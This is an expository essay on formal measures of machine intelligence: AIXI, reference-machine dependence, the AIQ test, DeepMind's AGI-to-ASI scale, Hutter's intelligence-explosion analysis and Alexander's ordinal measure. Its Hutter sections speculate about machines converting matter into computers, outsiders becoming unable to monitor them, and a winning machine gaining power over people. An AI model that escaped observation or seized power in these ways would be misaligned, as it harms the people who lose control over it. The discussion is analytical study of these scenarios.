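AIXI is the agent with the highest score. An agent's score is proportional to its expected reward in an environment drawn at random, with probabilities proportional to the environments' weights. AIXI acts as if its own environment had been drawn this way. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation and lowers the probability of the rest. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. It explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring.

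No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. AIXI also ranks first by construction, because Hutter designed it before the measure existed, and he and Legg derived the measure from an ordering of agents built around AIXI's equations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent has the maximal score exactly when its behavior is optimal under initial beliefs equal to the examiner's weights. A high score therefore partly reflects agreement between the agent's expectations and the examiner's.

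No agent can score higher than AIXI, but computable agents can get arbitrarily close to its score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this with an agent that stores AIXI's first k actions in a table, where k is so large that later rewards hardly matter. A series of machines could therefore improve forever without exceeding AIXI's score. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter asked what this limit means for an intelligence explosion. The mathematician Samuel Alexander has proposed measuring intelligence with infinite ordinal numbers instead.

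Once an examiner has fixed the reference machine, a difference in score has a meaning outside the scale, as a difference in expected reward in the lottery. But short programs dominate the lottery. If the shortest program for some game has 1,000 bits, playing that game perfectly rather than hopelessly raises the score by at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). Skill at one game usually helps with others, so the total benefit is larger. However small a share of the weight we ignore, though, a finite list of environments accounts for the rest, so two machines that differ enormously in the science they can do might have almost the same score.

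### Two environments, two reference machines

The choice of reference machine can determine how two agents rank. Suppose there are two environments, each with a left button and a right button, and the agent presses one button once in each. In the first environment, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. Agent A presses left with probability 0.9, and agent B presses right with probability 0.9. On one reference machine, the first environment has a complexity of 2 bits and the second has 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32, and A scores higher. On another machine the complexities are swapped, and B scores higher.

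| Agent | Reward where left pays | Reward where right pays | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.228 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.031 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.250 |

The best agent on each machine is the worst on the other, even though the agents themselves have not changed. A is more than four times as intelligent as B on the first machine and less than a quarter as intelligent as B on the second.

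The constant that limits how far two machines can disagree about complexity does not prevent this, since a constant of 3 bits is enough here. Complexity is an exponent in the formula, so 3 bits change a weight by a factor of 8, and 100 bits would change it by about 10³⁰. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) contains a similar result for trained predictors, in which a guarantee of good average performance keeps its form when the machine changes, but its constants grow exponentially with the length of the translating program.

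Learning can reduce this loss. Suppose the agent now presses many times, and the reward for a correct press is 1/2 on the first press, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. An agent that starts with the left button and switches if it gets nothing will receive a total reward of 1 where left is correct and 0.5 where right is correct. It scores 0.266 on the first machine and 0.156 on the second, where the best agent also scores 0.266. It loses about two-fifths of the available score on the second machine because it starts with the wrong expectation. In the one-press game, the agent that always pressed left lost seven-eighths. But if a wrong first press disabled both buttons for good, the agent could not use what it learned, and the loss would return to seven-eighths.

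### What Leike and Hutter proved

Leike and Hutter use permanent penalties like this one to show how badly the reference machine can distort the measure. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards and includes a slightly larger class of environments. They contrast AIXI with systems that only predict. Even if a universal predictor starts with poor expectations, it sees the correct answer after every guess, and changing the reference machine changes the bound on its errors only by a constant. An agent such as AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

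Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", as the dogma, and design a reference machine on which one environment is very simple. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the dogma, but after a single deviation it never gives any reward again. An AIXI built on this machine starts out believing that it is probably in that environment. Following the dogma never gives it evidence against this belief, because the environment looks exactly like a normal one until the agent deviates. They prove that for any threshold ε above zero, there is a machine on which AIXI follows the dogma whenever it expects the dogma to yield more than ε of the maximum reward.

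For example, suppose that AIXI earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and that following the dogma means getting only every third bit right. AIXI will get a third of the bits right, while guessing by coin toss would get half right on average.

Whichever machine is used to compute the measure, some AIXI built on another machine therefore scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, for any given AIXI, one can choose a scoring machine on which its first action leads to permanent zero reward and every other first action leads to permanent full reward. That AIXI then scores almost 0, while other agents score almost 1. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores within ε of the maximum.

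Leike and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, so we can't do without weights by counting only such clear cases. If two deterministic agents would act differently in some situation, one computable environment leads to that situation and then gives full reward forever for the first agent's choice and nothing for the second's, and another environment does the opposite. It follows that for any two agents whose rewards differ in some environment, some reference machine reverses their ranking. It also follows that Häggström's rule, which counts only clear cases, never ranks one agent above another if every computable environment counts as a dimension of intelligence.

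These results all show that there are bad machines, which Leike and Hutter call "unlucky or adversarial choices". The formula alone therefore cannot rule out absurd rankings, and Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". The results do not show that the languages programmers use, or very small universal machines, lead to such rankings.

### The defences that remain

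The simplest defence is to insist on a natural reference machine. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine, and suggested limiting the machine's complexity. They expected switching between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. That is plausible, but nobody has proved it, and nobody has a definition of "natural" that singles out one machine. Markus Müller tried to find one by letting universal computers emulate one another at random and asking how often each would appear in the long run, but he proved that no stable long-run distribution over all universal computers exists. He adds in the abstract, reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), that restricting the method to a subclass of computers might remove some of the dependence on the choice of machine.

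Another suggestion is to require that the scoring machine and some standard machine can translate each other's programs without adding many bits. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. A limit loose enough to admit a variety of ordinary machines may also admit some dogmatic ones. By their figures, programs for the ordinary machine need at most ten extra bits to run on a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.001. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mostly on how long the ordinary machine's description of itself and of the dogma is, and a dogma such as "do nothing" is short.

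People could also agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a minimal one as a "Schelling point", a choice people converge on because they expect others to do the same, and counts everyone's preferred languages as additions to it. Agreement would make scores comparable between laboratories, as agreement on the metre did for lengths. Unlike a change of units, however, a change of reference machine can alter which of two agents counts as more intelligent.

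Restricting the environments helps more. Leike and Hutter describe a class where the agent sees the full state of the environment and can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent also looks further ahead as it ages, it eventually performs as well as possible, even if it began with bad expectations. But this guarantee covers only the distant future, and the score also counts what the agent loses before then. And the restriction excludes every task in which an agent can do irreversible damage, which seems a large omission in a measure for powerful machines.

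Extra exploration can repair a dogmatic AIXI, but it changes the agent and leaves the scoring weights the same. One such agent, BayesExp, approaches the best possible average reward whatever machine it starts with. To do so, it must sometimes take actions it knows to be very damaging or dangerous.

Agents could also learn about the reference machine before the test. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) does something similar for prediction. Its ideal predictor divides its probability among all universal machines and updates those probabilities on a body of data, and its average excess error shrinks to zero as the data grow. An agent that practised on sample environments could learn which ones the test weights most heavily, though its score would then depend on the weights it had practised for. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) goes further and uses a language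 model as the reference machine, which makes simplicity depend openly on human culture.

None of these repairs would satisfy a critic who rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with Legg and Hutter that intelligence should be tied to good decisions in many environments, but rejects weighting those environments by simplicity. If this objection is right, even a perfectly natural reference machine would give the wrong weights.

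### The Legg–Veness test

The infinite sum cannot serve as a test because it is not computable. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces it with a finite list of weighted tasks, which is computable but requires someone to choose the tasks and weights. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original by drawing environments at random. They called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

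The test's reference machine is BF, a programming language with eight symbols. The test generates a program one random symbol at a time until it reaches an end marker, so short programs turn up more often without anyone having to calculate a weight. It then runs the program as an environment, lets the agent interact with it for a fixed number of rounds, and averages the agent's rewards over thousands of programs. This avoids the search for the shortest program, the step that makes K so hard to work with. The C-test, an earlier test that did carry out such a search, had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

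Some programs never stop, and no method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a round, and about 90 per cent stayed within the limit. They added an instruction for random events and set the rewards between −100 and +100. A random first bit determines whether every reward has its sign reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

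With rewards between 0 and 1, as in the original measure, the natural score for a random agent is 1/2. Ratios between agents' scores depend on whether we measure from this score or from zero reward. Suppose two agents score 0.6 and 0.7. The second is twice as intelligent as the first if we measure from the random agent's score, but only about 17 per cent more intelligent if we measure from zero reward. Both conventions are reasonable, so "twice as intelligent" has no fixed meaning even when the reference machine is fixed.

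Legg and Veness tested six agents, using 10,000 sampled programs for all but the slowest. The scores at 100,000 rounds came out in the order they expected:

1. Random, with a score of zero.
2. Freq, which tracks only the average reward of each action.
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, a method from 1989 that learns how good each action is in each situation.
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions.
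5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI.

With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn, but the order of the other agents did not change. MC-AIXI also has two settings that control how much computing power it uses. More planning consistently raised its score, while a longer memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight.

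The order of the agents also stayed the same after small changes to the machine, such as using tapes with 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5. BF was the first and only reference machine Legg and Veness had tried, which they found somewhat reassuring, since a sensible ranking on the first attempt suggests that sensible machines are not rare. But one machine with minor variations is weak evidence, as they acknowledged, and they had an idea of the right order before they started.

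Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiment and got similar scores for the simpler learners but different ones for MC-AIXI. He also found that the number of available actions made some difference, contrary to the original report. He judged the test reliable overall, but sensitive to its settings and perhaps not complex enough to distinguish between better agents.

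A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) ran the test on two deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks to learn from rewards. One used proximal policy optimisation, a method from 2017. The agents learned at very different speeds, but with enough training they reached about the same maximum AIQ as Q-learning. Either nearly three decades of progress made little difference to this kind of task, or the sampled environments were too simple to show it. Either way, a plot of maximum AIQ over those years would not show most of what changed in AI.

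The three studies tested no people and no language models. Legg and Veness describe a related experiment in which people did no better than simple Q-learning. They suspected that the environments, which were full of random structure, suited algorithms better than people. If they are right, the same would apply to much of the universal measure, since most short programs have nothing to do with anything people evolved or learned to do.

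The test has one advantage for measuring agents more capable than their examiners. The environment's program calculates the rewards, so nobody has to judge the agent's answers. Legg and Veness inspected some environments by eye and found that many programs of 30 symbols already "seemed quite incomprehensible", but the test could still score agents on them. However, the examiner doesn't learn the highest possible reward, and so can't tell how far the agent fell short of it.

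### The scale in "From AGI to ASI"

Few people now use the Legg–Hutter measure to test machines, but it still shapes how some researchers think about superintelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, use it to describe a continuum that runs from human-level machines to AIXI. Legg and Hutter are both among its authors. The report marks three places on the continuum:

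| Name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | Roughly as good as the median human at most cognitive tasks |
| ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Better than large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks people care about |
| Universal AI | AIXI, the theoretical limit |

Genewein and colleagues define an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, while taking at most a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology, because otherwise they could first build an ASI and have it solve the problem, and no machine could ever qualify. Genewein and colleagues rejected another definition, under which a machine is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference, partly because it might set a much higher bar.

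They state that their use of the Legg–Hutter score is "not literal". The score gives a formal answer to what intelligence amounts to as one includes more and more tasks, and because the scale is continuous, they see no need for exact thresholds. They mention the choice of universal machine as a shortcoming of the theory that may matter in practice. Whether the scale is continuous also depends on that choice. Leike and Hutter describe a machine on which an agent's first action nearly settles its score, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. Such a machine is contrived, but anyone who argues from a continuum has to assume that the reference machine is not like that.

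AIXI starts with no data and learns over its whole life, while a language model has finished most of its learning by the time people use it. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that the proper counterpart of AIXI is the method that trains the model. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. The model may do better on a narrow set of tasks, but AIXI eventually overtakes it as the set becomes broader. The distinction between a model and its training method affects claims about growth, because a company can improve a model by giving it more data without improving the method.

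Some algorithms approximate AIXI more closely as they get more computing power, so scores can in principle keep rising towards the limit. But Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in score. On this measure, computing power could grow exponentially while intelligence increases slowly.

In practice, the definition of ASI relies on the comparison with tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and nobody has calculated the Legg–Hutter score of a person, a language model or a research field. Comparing a machine with experts has a clearer meaning than a difference in score, but it is hard to carry out. For example, Genewein and colleagues list, among other achievements, an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an outside force, can break down in finite time. Mathematicians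 had worked on the problem for far longer than ten years, but never tens of thousands of them at once, so nobody knows whether such a group would have found the proof. Even if the group would have failed, an AI would need the same superiority in virtually every other field to meet the definition.

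## Hutter on whether intelligence can explode

If the Legg–Hutter measure is right, intelligence has a maximum, and it isn't obvious how something with a maximum could explode. Hutter discussed this problem in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, one of the 26 responses to Chalmers's paper. He agreed with nearly all of Chalmers's analysis and thought that a technological explosion worth calling a singularity might happen this century. But Chalmers had deliberately avoided defining intelligence, and Hutter thought this left it unclear what would explode. Machines might only become faster, for example, or they might change in ways that nobody could recognise as intelligence.

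### Speed without intelligence

Hutter starts from an argument that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and machines as capable as humans take over the work of designing computers. After two years their speed doubles, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the two years' work after that in six months, and so on. The periods add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. Hutter expects the laws of physics to stop the process earlier, but he thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the process could still come reasonably close to a singularity.

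The argument shows that the machines get faster, but not that they get more intelligent. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as logically independent and combines them by assuming that each new generation is 10 per cent more intelligent as well as twice as fast. Hutter asks what happens without that assumption. He imagines a society of software agents, the "insiders", who live in a simulated world while humans watch from outside. If new hardware runs the agents and their world twice as fast, every conversation and experiment takes half as long by an outside clock but otherwise goes exactly as before. The insiders notice no change unless they can see the outside world, which then seems to slow down. If their speed becomes infinite after four years, they live through an endless history in that time, but none of them need become more intelligent.

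Speeding up only the agent or only its environment does make a difference. Suppose a chess program examines a million positions a second and has ten seconds for each move. If the program and the clock both run twice as fast, it still examines ten million positions per move and plays the same games. It examines 20 million and probably plays better if only the program speeds up, but examines five million and probably plays worse if only the clock does.

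Both chess players can see the whole board, so the chess example doesn't show the effect of getting more information. Hutter points out that a faster environment also gives the agent more information. A doctor whose laboratory returns results in an hour instead of a day can order more tests before choosing a treatment. If the doctor instead thinks 24 times as fast while the laboratory stays slow, she can think more about each result but gets fewer results per hour of thinking.

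| What speeds up | Thinking per event | Information per hour of thinking | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and environment | Same | Same | The same, but sooner |
| Agent only | More | Less | Better reasoned, less informed |
| Environment only | Less | More | Better informed, less reasoned |

Hutter expects both kinds of gain to run out, because an agent can process only a limited amount of information, and a fixed amount of information may support only a limited amount of useful thought. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, apply the same point to AI research. Even digital researchers running at superhuman speed would have to wait for experimental results, especially from experiments in the physical world.

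The chess program also shows why speed and intelligence are hard to separate, because the extra positions it examines change its moves. The Legg–Hutter measure separates them by counting extra speed only when the agent uses it to choose better actions, so faster hardware makes an agent more intelligent only if its algorithm uses the hardware well. Hutter notes that many algorithms improve with more computing power but level off below the best possible performance on realistic learning problems. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar plateau in today's models, which they soon reach as they use more computing power on a question.

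The insiders could also use new hardware to increase their numbers. Each individual would then have no more computing power than before, so Hutter expects individual intelligence to stay bounded. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But Hutter sees no clear correlation between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

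Hutter also thought an intelligence explosion implausible if the amount of computing power stayed fixed, even if algorithms improved. That judgement seems less certain now. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three a year for about a decade. This doesn't show that algorithms alone could produce an explosion, because the people who found these improvements also had more hardware to experiment with every year.

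### What observers would see

Hutter distinguishes two ways in which computing power could explode. In an outward explosion, machines turn more and more matter into computers, and humans have to compete with them for resources or flee. In an inward explosion, machines turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and humans can watch from a safe distance. At first the humans could record events in the machines' world and replay them slowly, though they would fall further behind. Later their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could monitor only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties. The machines might send them summaries, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount. Hutter concludes that humans watching from outside might see intelligence increase up to a point, but would never witness a true intelligence singularity.

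He supports this by noting that, in information theory, perfectly compressed data look like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress them. Insiders would have reason to compress their data to save memory, so a society of increasing intelligence might look more and more like noise from outside.

This argument works better for messages than for their effects. Encrypted traffic between banks also looks like noise, but customers can see that their money has arrived. If the insiders designed a drug, outsiders could test it on patients without understanding the discussions that led to it. Chalmers similarly replied to Hutter that even an inward explosion would probably have external effects. An outward explosion might involve brief interaction with humans, or their sudden death. He agreed that outsiders were unlikely to observe the whole process.

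Hanson, in a blog post called *Hutter on Singularity*, questions whether outsiders would reach a point where they could no longer understand the changes. Foragers living outside farming societies, and farmers living outside industrial cities, found the changes harder to understand as they got faster, but never reached a sharp boundary. The precedent is of limited use, however, because foragers, farmers and city dwellers all had the same kind of brain. A forager's child could grow up to join a farming society, which a human child could not do with Hutter's insiders.

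The insiders are better placed to notice an explosion. Chalmers expects them to see some processes that have not sped up, and to notice qualitative differences when their algorithms improve. Software agents could also run a test that humans cannot, by keeping an exact copy of an ancestor and running it at their own speed on their current problems. If the ancestor did as well as its descendants, given the same information, only speed would have changed.

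Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither insiders nor outsiders experience it, and compares this to the question about a tree that falls when nobody is there to hear it. He defines a singularity as an infinite change in an observable quantity, so a singularity cannot be unobservable. But his definition of an intelligence explosion does not refer to observers, so by that definition an explosion could happen without anyone experiencing it.

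The answer also depends on why nobody notices. If the insiders notice nothing because everything has sped up equally, the ancestor would pass the test, and there has been no intelligence explosion. If outsiders see only noise, they don't know whether intelligence is increasing. An agent's Legg–Hutter score depends on what the agent would do in various environments, whether or not anyone is watching, so an explosion could happen even if outsiders couldn't measure it. A forecast of such an explosion would be less useful, though, because nobody outside could check whether it had happened.

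Genewein and colleagues raise a more practical version of the problem, asking whether we would recognise a superintelligence if we had one. They say we certainly wouldn't if we gave it only mundane tasks.

### Games with a best strategy

Hutter thought that clarifying what intelligence is might be the only way to make progress, and he considered the Legg–Hutter measure the most suitable notion for this. Using this measure brings back the problem of the maximum, which he introduced with two games.

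In a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, an intelligent player wins if possible and otherwise draws. A program can easily learn a perfect strategy by playing against itself. After that, no amount of computing power can make it more intelligent. It might play a trillion perfect games a second, which would be a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion.

Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every possible continuation to the end of the game, but this would take far too long on any real computer. Hutter thought in 2012 that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. Genewein and colleagues say that even a superintelligence will not be able to play provably perfect chess. In practice, chess programs can keep getting closer to the maximum but will not reach it. Hutter thinks the same is true of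 intelligence in general if we measure it by the Legg–Hutter score, with AIXI at the maximum.

A later theorem supports the comparison with a game by showing that general intelligence can be treated as skill at one enormously complicated game. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023), which Hutter co-wrote, considers measures that average an agent's performance over many environments. It proves that, under weak technical conditions, any such measure gives the same scores as performance in one particular environment, apart from a constant factor. That environment is a mixture of all the others. In effect, the agent faces one of them, chosen at random, without being told which.

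Hutter did not think this settled the matter. The real world is vastly richer than chess, perhaps without limit, and he allowed that the proper scale for intelligence in such a world might have no maximum. He added that such arguments are not easy to make rigorous.

### Stretching the scale

Rescaling a measure of intelligence can remove its upper limit. Suppose that the best possible chess program has intelligence I = 1, and that at time t the best existing program has intelligence t. Intelligence then rises steadily and reaches its maximum at time 1. Hutter replaces each score I with 1/(1 − I), which grows without limit as t approaches 1.

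| Original score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 | Infinite |

The programs, their order and their moves are the same as before, but measured intelligence now goes to infinity in a finite time. Hutter accepts that this is a mathematical singularity, but thinks it probably wouldn't come with a real intelligence explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible because a program at t + 0.001 seems only a tiny bit more intelligent than one at t, and a perfect program seems 1,000 times as intelligent as one at 0.001, not infinitely more.

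The example of tic-tac-toe supports Hutter's doubt, because the new scale gives a perfect player infinite intelligence, and many children play perfectly. But this argument still relies on intuition, and if only the order of the scores is meaningful, both scales are equally good.

The theorems on mixtures provide a better argument. An agent with a coin could toss it before starting, then behave like agent A throughout if it lands heads and like agent B if it lands tails. Agents in the Legg–Hutter framework have no coin and no private memory, but Alexander and colleagues construct one that performs identically. At each step, it works out from the actions so far how likely it is that A or B has been choosing them, and sets the probabilities of its next action accordingly. They prove that its score is the average of A's and B's scores, or the corresponding weighted average if the coin is biased.

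The rescaled scores don't have this property. If A scores 0.9 and B scores 0.99, the mixture scores 0.945. The rescaled scores of A and B are 10 and 100, which average 55, but the rescaled score of the mixture is only about 18.

Differences on the original scale are therefore meaningful. The step from 0.2 to 0.4 equals the step from 0.4 to 0.6, because an equal mixture of agents at 0.2 and 0.6 does as well on average as an agent at 0.4. The only changes of scale that preserve both this property and the order of the agents are those Stevens allowed for an interval scale. So once we have chosen a reference machine and accepted average reward as the standard, 1/(1 − I) is not an equally good scale.

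This justifies only part of what Hutter says. "1,000 times more intelligent" also requires a true zero, and zero on the Legg–Hutter scale does not mean an absence of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high. The lowest score belongs to a version of AIXI that tries to minimise its reward, which takes as much skill as AIXI needs to maximise it. An agent that scored 0.001 might therefore be extremely good at avoiding rewards, and it would make little sense to call AIXI 1,000 times more intelligent.

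One might also care about something other than average reward, such as how long a machine works before making a mistake. If I is the probability that it gets one step of a job right, and mistakes are independent, then 1/(1 − I) is the average number of steps up to and including its first mistake. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a machine that gets each step right with probability 0.9 succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 0.99 it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 0.999 it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. An employer might well find 1/(1 − I) more useful than I. The Legg–Hutter score is a different kind of quantity, however, because it counts the whole 100-step job as an environment and includes the machine's average reward for it. Even an infinite value of 1/(1 − I) means only that the machine makes no mistakes.

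### How a bounded rise could still be an explosion

Hutter suggests two reasons why a maximum might not prevent an intelligence explosion. One is that tiny differences near the top may have enormous consequences. If all the machines in a society are close to AIXI, a minute advantage in score might decide which machine survives, gains power or transforms the universe. He compares this to sport, where a split second can decide who wins, but admits that the analogy is weak.

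The winner of a 100-metre race gets the gold medal but is hardly faster than the runner-up. Similarly, an explosion in the power of the winning machine would not be an explosion in its intelligence, though the distinction would do little to reassure people living under that machine. Small advantages don't always decide contests, however. A tic-tac-toe player who makes one mistake in a thousand games draws nearly every game against a perfect player. Hutter would need a reason to think that small advantages decide conflicts between advanced machines. The weights in the measure give his suggestion some support, because complicated environments count for so little that a tiny difference in score can hide a large difference in, say, military planning.

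He also suggests that humans may be so far below the maximum that a bounded rise in intelligence would look like an explosion to us. Suppose that a dog scores 0.01, a human 0.02 and AIXI nearly 1. The gap between humans and AIXI would then be about 97 times the gap between dogs and humans. If a dog scored 0.5 and a human 0.9, the gap above humans would be smaller than the gap between dogs and humans. The result about mixtures makes these comparisons meaningful, but nobody knows the scores.

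Hutter thinks that humans are probably far from the highest possible intelligence. Dogs are more intelligent than worms and humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, and he sees no good argument that this progression stops with humans. Still, he could not rule out that people are already close to optimal at achieving their goals, because behaviour that once seemed irrational often turns out to be rational when we identify the right goal. This is weak evidence that humans would score highly on the Legg–Hutter measure, which fixes the rewards in advance, since almost any behaviour looks optimal if we choose the goal afterwards.

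The choice of reference machine makes the question even harder. Hutter assumed in 2012 that all of nature is computable, including the human mind. If so, the results of Leike and Hutter apply to people too, and a human could score near the top on one machine and near the bottom on another. The distance between human scores and the maximum score therefore has no fixed value until people agree on a reference machine.

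Hutter says that if humans were near the maximum possible intelligence, outsiders with good enough recording equipment could replay the machines' world in slow motion and understand it. This suggests a rough test that doesn't need a score. If people could follow everything the machines did, given enough time, the machines would be mainly faster. Failing to follow it even after years of study would be some evidence of a real difference in intelligence, though people can also fail to understand a computer program because it is badly documented.

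### What Hutter concludes

Hutter expects competition to make machines more intelligent. Agents that want computing power and use it well will tend to spread, and the others will die out. The society might eventually approach one made up of AIXIs, each limited only by its computing power. Since AIXI has an exact definition, he thinks researchers can study some features of such a society in advance. For example, they can study whether its members would improve themselves, which he considers likely. However, AIXI considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI isn't computable. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to a recent extension of the theory that lets such agents reason about one another.

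Hutter regards a speed explosion as inevitable in the scenario he describes, and he thinks it plausible that machines will perform better than humans in a wider range of environments. But he calls it "unclear" whether the result would be an intelligence explosion. The maximum on the original scale rules out infinite intelligence, but not a rapid rise far beyond the human level, which is all he means by an intelligence explosion. To predict such a rise, he would have to know how far humans are below the maximum and how quickly machines could approach it, and he estimates neither.

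## Alexander's ordinal measure and the argument that designers outrank their designs

Legg, Hutter and most others who try to measure intelligence score each agent with a real number. Samuel Alexander thinks this choice settles some questions about intelligence before anyone has studied them. His *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) instead uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. He proves that an agent that knows certain things about another agent always ranks above it. Designers usually know a lot about what they design, so he takes the theorem as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

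### What real numbers take for granted

Suppose each agent in a series scores at least 1 point higher than the last. If the first scores 100, the series passes a rival that scores 10,000 within 9,901 steps. With any fixed minimum gain above zero, the series eventually passes any rival's score. This follows from the Archimedean property of the real numbers, which holds whether or not the scores measure intelligence.

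Alexander sees no reason why intelligence must have this property. He imagines a master agent that spends eternity designing other agents. Each is significantly more intelligent than the one before, but the master deliberately keeps them all less intelligent than itself. If this is possible, no real-valued score can rank all these agents correctly and also rise by at least some fixed positive amount with every significant improvement.

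Chalmers's argument relies on the Archimedean property. He assumes that each machine improves on the last by at least δ, and concludes that the gains eventually add up to AI++. If intelligence works as it does in Alexander's story, machines could improve significantly in every generation forever without reaching AI++.

Some things in mathematics work this way, though the story does not show that intelligence does. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) gives as one example the time an algorithm takes on an input of size n. Algorithms that take n, n², n³, n⁴ and so on steps form an endless series, each much slower than the last on large inputs, but an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is slower than any of them on large enough inputs. Alexander calls it only "plausible" that machine intelligence has a similar structure.

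Real numbers can still rank the agents correctly. For example, the master could score 1 and its designs 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The gaps between successive designs then shrink towards zero, which looks like diminishing returns, but this misleads only readers who treat the scores as more than a ranking.

The Legg–Hutter measure, an agent's average reward across computable environments, has this limitation. Its scores lie between 0 and 1, so a series of agents can improve by 0.01 at most 100 times. A defender can reply that small gaps on this scale are accurate, because the better agent does earn only slightly more reward on average.

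Alexander therefore also objects to using real numbers for rewards. He argues that some tasks involve outcomes that no quantity of lesser outcomes can match. In one of his examples, a red button pays 1 on every press, while a blue button pays an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and each later power of two, and nothing on other presses. If a programmer replaces the infinite reward with a million, the agent will eventually prefer the red button, because after press 1,048,576 the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and that many red presses would earn more than a million.

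It is less clear that any real task is like this. Alexander cites research on cancer treatment in which a patient's death should be avoided no matter what. But doctors and patients accept small risks of death for lesser benefits, such as pain relief, so a large finite penalty may describe their preferences better than an infinite one.

### Programs that print programs

The smallest infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the counting numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and many more. Alexander introduces ordinals with computer programs that print other programs. Each program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than the ordinals of all the programs it prints.

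| Program | What it prints | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
| End | Nothing | 0 |
| Print "End" | The program for 0 | 1 |
| Print "Print 'End'" | The program for 1 | 2 |
| A loop that adds one more print command each time | The programs for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on | ω |
| Print the loop | The program for ω | ω + 1 |
| The same loop, starting from the program for ω | The programs for ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on | ω·2 |
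| A loop that writes such loops | The programs for ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on | ω² |

A program stands for an ordinal only if everything it prints also stands for one. If we start with such a program and keep moving from a program to one of its outputs, we must eventually reach one that prints nothing. A program that prints its own text therefore doesn't qualify. Programs that qualify are called codes of ordinals.

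Anyone can keep adding print commands to get ω + 1, ω + 2 and ω + 3. Reaching ω·2 requires noticing the pattern and writing a loop, and reaching ω² requires noticing a pattern among the loops. Alexander conjectures that each such shortcut takes more intelligence than the ones before. No program can print all the codes and nothing else, because that program would also be a code, and its ordinal would have to be greater than itself.

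The argument relies mainly on the fact that ordinals can increase forever but cannot decrease forever. The first step down from ω, for example, leads to a finite number. If that number is a million, at most a million more steps remain.

### The measure

Alexander applies the measure to idealised agents, which know only truths and know everything that follows logically from what they know. A computer program could list everything they know, given unlimited time. They do not act or observe anything, and he compares them to an intelligent system left alone in an empty room with nothing to do but state theorems.

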